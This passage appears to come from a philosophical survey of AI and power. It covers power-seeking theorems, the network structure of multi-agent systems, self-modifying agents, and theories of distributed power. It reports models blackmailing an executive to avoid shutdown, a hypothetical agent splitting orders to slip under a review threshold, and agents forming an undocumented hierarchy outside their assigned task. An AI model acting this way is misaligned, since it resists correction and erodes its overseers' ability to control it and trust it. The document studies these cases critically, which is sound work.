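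The right path also includes the best of the four outcomes for three quarters of goals, because each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. This fraction matches the 3/4 above only because the distribution is uniform. The earlier figure measures how well the agent can expect to do on the right path, while this one measures how often going right is better than going left.

Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and do one of three activities. If each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal favours, three quarters of possible goals favour staying on. With 99 activities, the share would be 99 per cent. The calculation does not assume that the agent wants to live or enjoys being in charge.

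The result also doesn't depend on drawing values at random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put the highest value on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the possibilities opened up by one action include a copy of those opened up by another, then under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the first action as favour the second. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore better for most goals, even those unrelated to the game's score.

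### What the theorems leave open

An action that leads to more power is not always best for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one step leads to power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of goals. This is possible because power is an average over goals. Suppose one path is worth 0.5 whatever the goal, while a second is worth 0.4 for two thirds of goals and 1 for the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.6, but the first is better for most goals.

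The measure also includes only one agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why that would happen. The theorems are about power-to, so they don't answer Bales's question about who loses.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe must show much more than that power is useful. It must show that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also points out that the theorems' notion of power matches none of Bales's three forms of disempowerment. An agent whose only goal was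 to save the whales would seek power in the theorems' sense by getting into a better position to save them.

Thorstad also questions what we can learn by counting goals. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there, which would make the shutdown problem easy to solve. If we doubt that this would work on a clever agent, we should also doubt that we can learn much from the number of states about whether it would resist being switched off.

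A related objection is that an agent's likelihood of causing harm depends on how it acquired its goals, not just on how many harmful actions are possible. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her across, but a well-brought-up passer-by is still unlikely to harm her. Thorstad thinks the same applies to a system that has learned reasonably well from reasonably good training. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and that dangerous power-seeking doesn't follow without further assumptions about what the agents want.

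Turner has become one of the critics. The theorems describe perfect behaviour for a given reward, but training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network's parameters, and the trained network need not be pursuing it. Turner now agrees that focusing on perfect behaviour was misguided, and says he lost thousands of hours to work on the theorems because he was confused about reward. He also points out that neural networks often generalise well, even though vastly more functions fit their training examples than generalise from them. Simple counting would predict that networks memorise the examples and fail on everything else.

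A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the requirement of perfect behaviour. It covers many decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their goal, and Turner thinks its results are more likely to apply to real systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but warns that it often won't help predict what an agent will do, because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others.

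The theorems seem to show that a system could have reason to avoid being switched off without any special motive to survive, but experiments are needed to find out how likely a trained system is to act on that reason. In a small experiment, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about ethics may not match what it does as an agent with a task to complete.

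### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies as agents in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

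Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models almost never resorted to blackmail when they faced neither a conflict with their goal nor a threat of replacement. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even when the company still shared their goal. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

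The results fit instrumental convergence well. The models had a goal, an obstacle and a means of removing it, and some wrote out that reasoning before sending the threat. But the emails also read like a thriller plot, with a secret next to a deadline and few other ways out, so a model trained on human writing might have continued the story in the obvious way. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

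In another test, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with a test, although a model's statements are weak evidence of what it believes, if it has any beliefs.

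*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming by AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the earlier researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, and that AI researchers are at risk of doing the same. The blackmail experiment compared many models and varied the conditions, so its evidence is more than anecdotal. But it can't show whether the models made threats because they had a motive or because they were reproducing a familiar plot.

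The blackmail result is a problem for Heylighen's theory. He argues that language models give morally acceptable answers by default because the texts they learn from rarely contain criminal plans. But novels and history books contain many such plans, and science fiction often features machines that fight back when someone tries to switch them off. His view that models choose plausible continuations could explain the blackmail quite well, but if so, choosing plausible continuations protects against harmful behavior less than he thinks.

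Whether the model made the threat because it had a motive or because it was following a story matters little to the executive, but it matters more to anyone trying to prevent another threat. Neither explanation implies that the model was seeking rank or rule over people.

Training can also greatly reduce such behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but not in separate audits.

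These findings support Thorstad's point that a system's behavior depends on its training, not only on how useful power is. They also show that a good score on one test can mislead, because the training that most resembled the test carried over least to other situations.

### Overseeing incentives

An AI system's incentives are easier to study from outside than any ambition it might have. Before an agent starts work, its overseers can ask what extra money, access or freedom from checks would help it with its task, and whether it has any way of getting them. If the danger were ambition, they would have to look for it inside the system, and an ambitious system might hide it.

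Suppose the hospital group's manager decides to review only orders above $10,000. An agent that needs $24,000 worth of gloves quickly will get them sooner by placing three orders of $8,000, which the manager won't see. Splitting the order gives the agent some freedom from oversight, which is power-seeking on a very small scale and requires no ambition. The manager could have predicted the split from the rule and prevented it by applying the limit to each agent's total daily orders from each supplier.

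Carlsmith discusses how people might prevent unintended power-seeking by controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. The hospital group could ask its agents to buy this month's supplies rather than to cut costs indefinitely. It could prevent any agent from raising its own spending limit. It could also arrange for another agent to take over unfinished orders after a shutdown, so that an agent whose goal is to get the gloves delivered has less reason to resist being switched off. Carlsmith thinks all these approaches face problems, especially because an objective that looks right may differ from what people want.

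Punishing power-seeking after the fact is risky. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if power-seeking often leads to useful results, training against the cases people notice could reward power-seeking that goes unnoticed. The manager could review some orders at random, so that agents can't arrange their purchases around the rule. But one manager can review so few orders that any particular one would probably go unchecked.

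Studying incentives also works only if somebody has something to gain. It would have given the manager no warning about the glove maker, because none of the agents got a bigger budget, more access or less supervision by dropping the firm.

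## Whether networked, self-modifying systems fit the model of ruler and ruled

Nobody ordered the purchasing agents to drop the glove maker, and none of them gained by it. A critic of the hierarchical view could take this as typical of systems that are spread over a network and rewrite themselves, and argue as follows:

1. Power-over needs an identifiable holder and an identifiable subject.
2. In a network of copies and sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task), nobody can single out a holder.
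3. A system that rewrites itself does not stay the same holder.
4. Control runs both ways, because the people who oversee such a system depend on it.

The critic concludes that the model of ruler and ruled does not fit these systems. If that is right, a network could not be the machine master Sparrow fears. People also could not rule the network by giving it orders, because there would be no particular entity to receive them.

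### Holders that are not individuals

Lazar calls power-over a two-place relation, in which A has power over B. He allows A and B each to be an individual, a *group* or an *aggregate*. A group is a set of people with some internal structure, such as rules for joining or for making decisions, and an aggregate is a set of people without any. Meta is a group, while the users of Facebook are an aggregate.

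Companies are a counterexample to the first premise if "holder" means a single person. Dozens of people who have never met may write a bank's lending policy, but the bank itself turns an applicant down. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat an institution as a single human stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They leave open when an institution meets this condition, and point out that it can stop doing so, for example when the makers of a powerful system come into conflict over how to use it.

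The word "identifiable" causes a further problem. An anonymous blackmailer has power over a victim who pays without knowing who the blackmailer is. So power-over may need a holder, but not one that anybody can identify. This weakens the argument, because the second premise says only that nobody can single out a holder in the network. To reach the conclusion, the critic would have to show that no holder exists, which is much harder. Still, a holder nobody can find is a serious practical problem. Lukes wanted to locate power partly to assign responsibility, and nobody can hold an unknown party responsible.

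It is harder to say whether aggregates have power. Facebook's users could ruin Meta by all leaving, so in one sense they have power over it. But Lazar also holds that all power is ultimately exercised by agents, and users who have never conferred can hardly decide to leave together. The 40 purchasing agents are also an aggregate, which is why they failed Pettit and List's test.

### How many agents there are

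Even the number 40 depends on what one counts. All the purchasing agents run on one model, so someone could count them as one system with 40 sets of instructions. If each agent starts a fresh copy of the model for every order, someone could instead count the 2,000 copies that run in a day, most of them perhaps for a few minutes.

Bales notes that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and therefore how to count them. What looks like many systems might be many threads of a single one. He leaves the question open because it makes no difference to his argument about takeover. Critch and Krueger suggest that both descriptions, a collection of interacting systems and one composite system, may be useful in some situations.

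For questions about power, the useful count depends on what somebody wants to do. Directors who want to stop the purchasing need to count accounts, and there is one. An investigator who wants to know why the glove orders stopped has to read each agent's instructions separately. An insurer worried that all the agents could fail in the same way on the same day should count models, and there is also one.

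Published counts measure something else. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted at MIT, lists products. According to its *Further Details*, a product included at the end of 2025 had to work with little human oversight, pursue complex goals using other software at least three times on its own initiative, be able to change things in its environment, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be available to the public off the shelf and be prominent in some way, for instance because its developer was worth at least a billion dollars.

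Only 12 systems fall into the index's category of chat applications with agentic tools, though each entry can represent any number of running copies. The hospital's purchasing agents would not qualify for the index because they do only one kind of work, and neither would a system that a company keeps for its own staff. There are good reasons to leave these out of a catalogue of notable products, but we can infer very little from its length about how many agents are running.

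Identifying agents raises the same choice as counting them. Suppose the glove maker's software could read a label on every message. The firm could learn from a label for the customer's account whom to complain to, but not whether it was dealing with the same agent as last week. A label for the running copy would help to trace a particular decision, though that copy might already have shut down. The firm would probably be better off with the account label, and the hospital group's investigators would want both.

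None of these counts shows whether the agents act together. Bales thinks cooperation among AI systems would depend partly on whether they can do the reasoning it requires and whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. Copies of the same model might not need to cooperate much. Given similar records of a supplier's late replies, they are likely to reach similar conclusions without exchanging a message, and the combined effect can look planned. This may fully explain what happened to the glove maker.

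### Ten nodes in three shapes

Whether a network has anything like a ruler depends partly on how its parts connect. Suppose a network has ten agents, and removing an agent also removes its links.

In a *star*, one agent is the hub and each of the other nine links only to it. Removing the hub leaves the nine unable to reach one another, while the network stays connected if any other agent is lost. Somebody who knows which agent is the hub can break up the star with one removal, but somebody who removes an agent at random has only a one in ten chance of doing so.

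In a *ring* of ten agents, each agent links to two neighbours, which makes ten links. Removing one agent leaves a connected chain of nine, so splitting the ring takes two removals. The two agents must not be neighbours, because removing neighbours leaves a connected chain of eight. Of the 45 possible pairs, ten are neighbours and the other 35 split the ring. Removing two agents on opposite sides leaves two chains of four.

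A *full mesh* links each of the ten agents to every other, which takes 45 links. Removing agents never splits the network. After any five are removed, the other five can still reach one another directly. Even if nine are removed, the last one may be able to carry on with the work.

The links in a network show only who can reach whom, so a star need not be a monarchy, and a mesh may still have a ruler. The hub of a star may only forward messages, like a telephone exchange. The members of a committee can all talk to one another and still do whatever the chair suggests. If the chair were removed, the others could still talk to one another but might be unable to decide anything.

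The shapes also leave out what the agents run on. Suppose a single account pays for all ten agents in the mesh. That account is a chokepoint, a part of the network that the others cannot easily route around, so cancelling it stops all ten agents even though the mesh has no hub. If three companies instead pay for four, three and three of the agents, cancelling the largest account leaves six that can still reach one another, and all three companies would have to cancel to stop the whole network.

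Many teams of agents have a coordinating agent that hands out the work, and somebody usually holds the account that pays for it. This is a fairly good answer to the premise that nobody can single out a holder of power. But each role gives only limited power. A coordinating agent may have little choice about which tasks to hand out. The account holder can shut everything down but may still not know how to get the agents to treat one supplier better.

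### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, an internal system at OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work.

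The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could send messages within their own group. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

OpenAI's staff made many of the larger decisions. They chose the problems and gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents, so that some tried to prove that the flow stays smooth and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When a further trained version of the model became available midway, they switched the agents to it.

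From the outside, this looks a lot like ruler and ruled. The company set the task, moved the workers around and replaced the model they ran on. It also paid for the solution, and someone presumably had to approve the spending. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

How the agents were organized is much less clear. OpenAI calls them a system of coordinating agents, which could mean that a few agents directed thousands or that all of them negotiated as equals. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, while Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes them as working largely autonomously. Both can be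 right if people chose what to work on and the agents worked out how. Neither description shows whether some agents gave orders to others.

The number of messages gives limited evidence of how the agents were connected. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs. If every message had one recipient, at most about 5 per cent of the pairs exchanged one, so the agents did not use anything close to a full mesh, even if any of them could have written to any other. This limit does not apply if they posted messages for everyone to read. A record of who wrote to whom would help, but someone would still have to read the messages to tell orders from suggestions.

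In another case, a coordinator appeared without anyone having planned for one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, found one another and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to the rest. The critic would have expected a network like this to have no one at the top. But having an agent at the top was little comfort to the people responsible, because the hierarchy was undocumented and investigators had to reconstruct it afterwards.

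### Four ways a system can change itself

The premise about self-modification covers changes of very different depths, from an edited note to a new model.

The shallowest changes are to memory and instructions, the text an agent reads before it acts. Many agents in use in late 2026 keep notes from one task to the next, and the hospital's agents also edit their own instructions. These changes leave the model itself the same, and anyone with access can read the notes and delete a line. But a harmful line may look ordinary, as the remark about slow replies did.

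An agent that writes programs can also change its tools and code. Suppose a purchasing agent spends too long comparing price lists, so it writes a short program to compare them and keeps using it. If the program skips any list that arrives after noon, the program could drop the glove maker even though nothing in the agent's instructions is about that firm. A programmer could find the fault by reading the code, but the manager who approves orders might not think to look there.

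Trained parameters are harder to inspect. A model has billions of them, and an engineer who compares two versions can see which numbers changed but usually can't tell how the change will affect the model's behavior. The model company usually makes these changes, as OpenAI did when it switched its agents to a further trained model. They count as self-modification only when the system helps train itself, for example by writing practice problems or grading answers. Either way, the agent's notes can stay the same while the model that processes them changes. If the hospital group's model company released an update, all 40 agents might start to treat "slow to reply" as a reason to drop a firm instead of a reason to order early.

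The deepest form of self-modification is building a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the data and code behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had all but solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is still some way from designing a new model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, no AI system has yet designed its successor entirely on its own, though Anthropic warns that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

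The Decoder reported that Claude supplied more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, though the article's headline puts the share at over 90 per cent. It also reported that engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.

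These figures don't measure who directs the work. An engineer who knows exactly what a program should do, and rejects three drafts before accepting the fourth, has directed the work even if Claude wrote every line. Another engineer might ask Claude what to build next, agree, and approve the result after a glance. Both would add to the share of code that Claude writes, and both could describe the work as supervised. The estimate for research is more relevant because it is about leading the work, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

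In a partial outside review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

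METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The public therefore has decent evidence that AI is helping to build its successors, but very little evidence about which decisions people still make.

Responsibility gets harder to trace along such a chain. Critch and Krueger ask whether, if system A builds system B and B causes a catastrophe, A has brought it about. They leave the question open, but note that anyone making a scientific claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe has to settle it first. A safety test of A that ignores what A might build would give little assurance.

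### Why approval of one version may not cover the next

Suppose the hospital group's manager approves any edit that leaves at least 99 per cent of an agent's purchasing decisions unchanged. If each edit changes a random 1 per cent of decisions, only about half of the decisions will still be untouched after 69 edits, because 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. An agent that makes three edits a day would reach that point in 23 days. The manager could detect the cumulative change by comparing each new version with the one originally approved instead of the one before it.

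Comparing versions of a model doesn't help when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A company might test one copy thoroughly and then run 10,000 copies that exchange messages. The agents that formed a hierarchy during OpenAI's security test were supposed to be working alone, so testing each one alone would not have covered what they did together.

Critch and Krueger suggest a different way to decide when a new approval is due. They write about *prepotent* AI, which would transform the world and which people could not stop once it was in use. If a system becomes prepotent after its release, they count that moment as the deployment of a prepotent system, because the loss of control may be much the same as if it had been prepotent when released. The hospital group could adopt a modest version of this rule, under which an agent's approval lapses as soon as the agent gains a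 listed ability, such as removing suppliers from the register. The rule's effectiveness would depend on how well the group could detect when an agent had gained such an ability.

AI companies are considering similar limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company commit not to pass certain thresholds until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. One possible measure is *pretraining loss*, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems in a repeating cycle) without human oversight.

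But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and to be helpful and honest. Two models with the same loss could therefore behave quite differently. New notes or tools would not change the loss either. A limit on loss could slow the building of successors, which may well be the most important kind of change to slow, but somebody else would have to deal with the shallower kinds.

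### Whether a changed system still holds the same power

A system can change beyond what was approved and still keep its power. Similarly, a legislature that amends the constitution, even the part that sets out its own powers, still rules afterward. The French state has kept the power to tax under all five of its republics.

In such cases, the system's position carries over, with the means and recognition that go with it. A purchasing agent's position consists of its budget, its passwords and the suppliers' willingness to accept its orders. An agent that kept these could still drop a supplier after changing every line of its instructions and moving to a new model, while an exact copy without the passwords could not. This is structural power in one of the senses Abizadeh distinguishes, the power someone has because of their place in a structure.

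The agents in the security test provide a real example. According to Axios, the agent that set up their message board was running short of computing budget, so it handed its work to a new agent with a larger budget left, which then took over assigning jobs. The other agents had a coordinator before and after the handover, whether or not the two coordinators were the same agent.

The comparison with states has a weak point. A state usually changes its rules in public and by a known procedure, so people can find out what they are now subject to. When a state doesn't do this, they may lose a lot. In 1918, the Bolsheviks refused to pay the tsar's debts, and lenders who had trusted the old Russian government had to deal with a new one. An agent that rewrites itself at night could likewise abandon an understanding it had reached with a supplier the day before. The supplier's best protection would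 be a contract with the hospital group, which remains bound whatever happens to the agent.

### Depending on what one oversees

Generals depend on their soldiers and still command them. On Castelfranchi's account, this dependence gives the soldiers some power over the general, and mutinies suggest that he is right. But the power each side has over the other doesn't have to be equal or concern the same things. The soldiers may be able to bring down the general by refusing to fight, while on an ordinary day the general decides where they march.

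It is also less clear that dependence on software gives the software any power. People in a town may depend entirely on a bridge, but the bridge has no power over them because it can't choose what it does. An agent would be different if it could use the hospitals' need for gloves to get something in return, but nothing in the purchasing agents' behaviour suggests that they can. Dependence on the agents may give more power to the companies that could withdraw them.

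Dependence mainly makes commands more disruptive, which is why the directors would hesitate to stop the agents. If staff needed five days to take over the ordering by telephone and the storerooms held enough gloves for three, stopping the agents would mean two days without gloves. With a week's supply, the gloves would outlast the changeover, so the directors could stop the agents over a much smaller complaint.

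Depending on a system for information about itself is worse than depending on it for supplies. The directors rely on the agents for gloves, but they can open a cupboard and see whether the gloves have arrived. If they also rely on AI to tell them what the agents have been doing, they may have no independent way to check. The investigators of the security test had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to make sense of it, and Axios reported that these agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. The investigators at least knew about these mistakes, because they had checked some of the work.

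Critch and Krueger separate three abilities that people need when they delegate to AI. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do, *instruction* is conveying what it should do, and *control* is keeping or regaining charge when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. People can lose comprehension but keep the other two. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff could instruct the agents and replace the model they ran on, but no one could have followed the 2.7 million messages as they came in, which would take a month to read at one per second, day and night.

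In that case it hardly mattered, because the result could be checked without the messages. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A false step would have failed the check no matter which agent had proposed it, or why. No such check exists for whether a hospital group has treated its suppliers fairly, and most of what people want from AI agents is more like buying gloves than proving theorems. The premise about dependence is therefore strongest where people can't judge the result without relying on the system's own account of it.

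### Which premises survive

The first premise holds only in a weaker form. If only agents can have power, as Lazar holds, there must still be a holder, but it can be a company and need not be identified. The premise about self-modification is wrong about power, which stays with whoever controls the budget and the passwords, but right about approval. The person in charge can still command a system they depend on, though dependence can leave them poorly informed or make the consequences of using that command too serious.

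The premise that nobody can single out a holder of power is false for a network that one organisation pays for and can switch off, even if it has 10,000 agents. The premise is much more plausible when the network has several owners. The hospital group can stop its own 40 agents, and each supplier can stop the agents that bargain for it, but no one can direct or stop the market these agents form together. The ruler-and-ruled model still describes what each owner can do to its own agents, but it explains little about the interactions between different owners' agents.

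Networks with several owners are likely to become more common. Critch and Krueger argue that one party rarely keeps sole control of a powerful system for long, because outsiders want a share in it, its makers can earn money by selling copies, and rivals try to build their own. The hospital group can be made to explain why the glove maker's orders stopped, but there may be nobody the glove maker can ask why every buyer in the country now expects a reply within the hour.

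## Distributed power, in which control belongs to a network of people and things

If every buyer in the country expects a reply within the hour, a glove maker has to meet that expectation or lose business, even though nobody has ordered it to. Some theorists would call this *distributed power*, which belongs to the links among many people and things and to no single holder. People often cite the philosopher Michel Foucault, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Manuel Castells, and the legal and political theorist David Singh Grewal together as sources of the idea, but these four disagree about whether objects take part in power and whether anybody holds it.

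### Power as something people exercise

Foucault thought that power exists only when somebody exercises it. People can't own it as they own money, and someone who submits to it in one relationship may exercise it in the next. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) describes it as a way of acting on other people's actions by shaping what they are able to do. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till exercises power in this sense, because it makes one choice easier than another without forcing anyone to buy them.

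A master who never gives his slave an order is a hard case for the view that power exists only in use, because on that view he seems to have no power. Foucault could answer that a slave who watches the master's mood and keeps out of the way is already behaving differently because of the master, so the power is in use. He and Pettit would then disagree only about whether an ability to interfere counts as power when it doesn't affect what anyone does.

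*Michel Foucault* (Hendricks, 2014) collects passages in which Foucault says that power works only on people who could respond in more than one way. Every power relation therefore leaves some room for resistance. Foucault kept the word "domination" for relations that have become fixed. Wives in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries could deceive their husbands, take their money or refuse them sex, but none of this reversed the situation. Foucault's test is whether the wife could change the relation, rather than the republican test of whether the husband could interfere at will.

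Foucault rejects the model of ruler and ruled most directly in *Method*, a chapter of *The History of Sexuality*. He denies that power is rooted in a division between the two, and warns against looking for a headquarters that directs it. In his account, large-scale domination exists but rests on many local relations in families, workplaces and institutions. He also claims that power relations are both intentional and "nonsubjective". Each local tactic has a purpose, but the tactics can combine into a strategy that nobody invented.

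This describes the loss of the glove orders rather well. Each agent's line about slow replies had a local purpose, such as avoiding late deliveries, but together the lines amounted to a policy of buying from firms large enough to answer messages at all hours. Foucault also thought that power and knowledge produce each other. The glove maker became a "slow" supplier only when the agents began timing its replies, and the label then gave them a reason to drop it.

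Foucault's theory that power is everywhere gives little help in deciding whom to complain to. However, he also made the practical suggestion of starting with resistance and working back to what people are resisting. Some nurses, for example, might be hiding boxes of the gloves they prefer, or secretly phoning a supplier to bypass the agents. Asking them why could be a quicker way to find where the agents' decisions cause trouble than reading 40 sets of instructions.

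### Power as the result of enrolling others

Latour and his colleague Michel Callon founded *actor-network theory*, in which an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens, including a door or a scallop. *The power of associations* (Latour, 1986) starts from the paradox that when somebody merely has power, nothing happens, and when they exert it, other people do all the work. Latour concludes that power is a consequence of what those other people do, so it can't explain their actions.

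Suppose a hospital director orders every ward to use a cheaper glove. In Latour's *diffusion* model, the order travels under its own force until something resists it. In his *translation* model, the order spreads only because each person who receives it acts on it for their own reasons and changes it a little. The storekeeper cooperates to clear a shelf. A senior nurse cooperates to please the director, but keeps some of the old gloves for staff with allergies. The director's power consists of this cooperation and would mostly disappear if the storekeeper and the nurses lost interest.

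Objects can make such arrangements last. In one of Latour's examples, a hotel manager tired of losing room keys attaches a heavy weight to each one. Guests who ignored a polite notice now hand in their keys because they don't want the weight in their pockets. A spending limit in purchasing software can similarly keep restricting purchases long after the manager who chose it has left.

Callon studied researchers who wanted to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They needed the fishermen to cooperate and also the scallops, whose larvae had to attach themselves to the researchers' equipment. The researchers tried to make themselves an *obligatory passage point*, which everyone else has to go through to get what they want. This is close to a chokepoint, but the researchers had to keep persuading people to go through it. In the end, fishermen dredged up the scallops the researchers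 were protecting.

Critics such as the philosopher Susanne Lettow object that the approach blurs the difference between human and non-human action, and so obscures the domination of some people by others. Another difficulty is Latour's standard of evidence, which requires anyone who says that something acts to point to the traces it leaves. Software leaves many traces, but none of the orders it never places, so an investigator working from the order book would miss the glove maker.

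### Castells's four kinds of power

Castells is much more willing to say who is powerful. Castells (2011), in *A Network Theory of Power*, defines power as the capacity to impose one's will on others, which Weber would have recognised, but he bases this capacity on the structure of society. He distinguishes four kinds of power, with confusingly similar names:

- *Networking power* is the power that members of a network have over people outside it. The hospital group exercises it when it decides which firms may trade with its agents at all.
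- *Network power* is the power of the standards that everyone in the network has to accept, such as replying within the hour.
- *Networked power* is the power that some members have over others, as a large buyer has over a small supplier. It takes a different form in each network.
- *Network-making power* is the ability to set a network's goals or to connect it with other networks.

Castells cites research which found that, as a network grows, the disadvantage of being outside it increases faster than the benefit of being inside.

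Castells considers network-making power the most important kind. He calls the people who set a network's goals *programmers* and those who control the connections between networks *switchers*. A switcher might link universities with businesses, so that the universities get money and the businesses get expertise and respectability. Castells denies that a single elite does all the programming and switching. Armies can't prevent a financial crash, for example, and the financial markets may escape the control of any regulator. The holders of power are often networks themselves. He insists that these networks consist of people with projects and interests and are not automata, so objects such as Latour's weighted keys would not count as holders of power.

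People resist power in the same two ways. They can reprogram a network, as campaigners do when they persuade investors to judge companies by their environmental record. Or they can block a switch, for example with campaign finance rules that weaken the link between business and politics.

The hospital's directors are programmers in this sense, and they can do more than give the agents orders or stop them. For example, they could add a goal of keeping at least two suppliers for every item, one of them small. But the agents rewrite their own instructions, so they do some of the programming too. This is hard to describe with a theory in which only people are programmers.

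### Why a worse standard can win

Castells takes the idea of network power from Grewal. In *Network Power*, a talk about his book on globalisation, Grewal (2008) argues that someone who learns English for work may be right to feel both that they chose to and that they had no choice. People adopt some standards for *intrinsic* reasons, because of their own qualities, and others for *extrinsic* reasons, because of who else uses them. Most people who learn English as a second language do so for extrinsic reasons.

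Suppose standard A is worth 5 to each user for its own qualities, and standard B is worth 8. Every existing user adds 0.1 to the value of a standard, because they are one more person to deal with. A has 100 users and B has 10. A newcomer compares:

A: 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15

B: 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9

The newcomer chooses A, although B is the better standard. This makes A worth 15.1 to the next newcomer, while B is still worth 9. B's quality advantage of 3 equals the value added by 30 users, so newcomers will keep choosing A as long as it leads B by more than 30 users.

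If all 110 people used B, it would be worth 19 to a newcomer, whereas A would be worth 16 if they all used A. But nobody can move everyone to B alone, because anyone who leaves A for B swaps a standard worth about 15 for one worth about 9. If 31 of A's users moved together, A would have 69 users and B would have 41, and newcomers would prefer B because it would be worth 12.1 to them and A only 11.9. The 31 would still be worse off than before until enough others followed, so they would need to trust one another a good deal, or have some authority organise the move.

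A free and perfect translator between the standards would solve the problem without anyone having to switch. Users of either standard could then deal with all 110 people, which would make A worth 16 and B worth 19.

Grewal calls this pull a form of power even though nobody gives a command and each person consents. Many small choices can leave people who join later with only one realistic option. A standard can also outlast whoever first spread it. Grewal describes a "threshold of inevitability", which English passes if most new learners learn it from non-native speakers. After that, people would go on using English even if the United States vanished.

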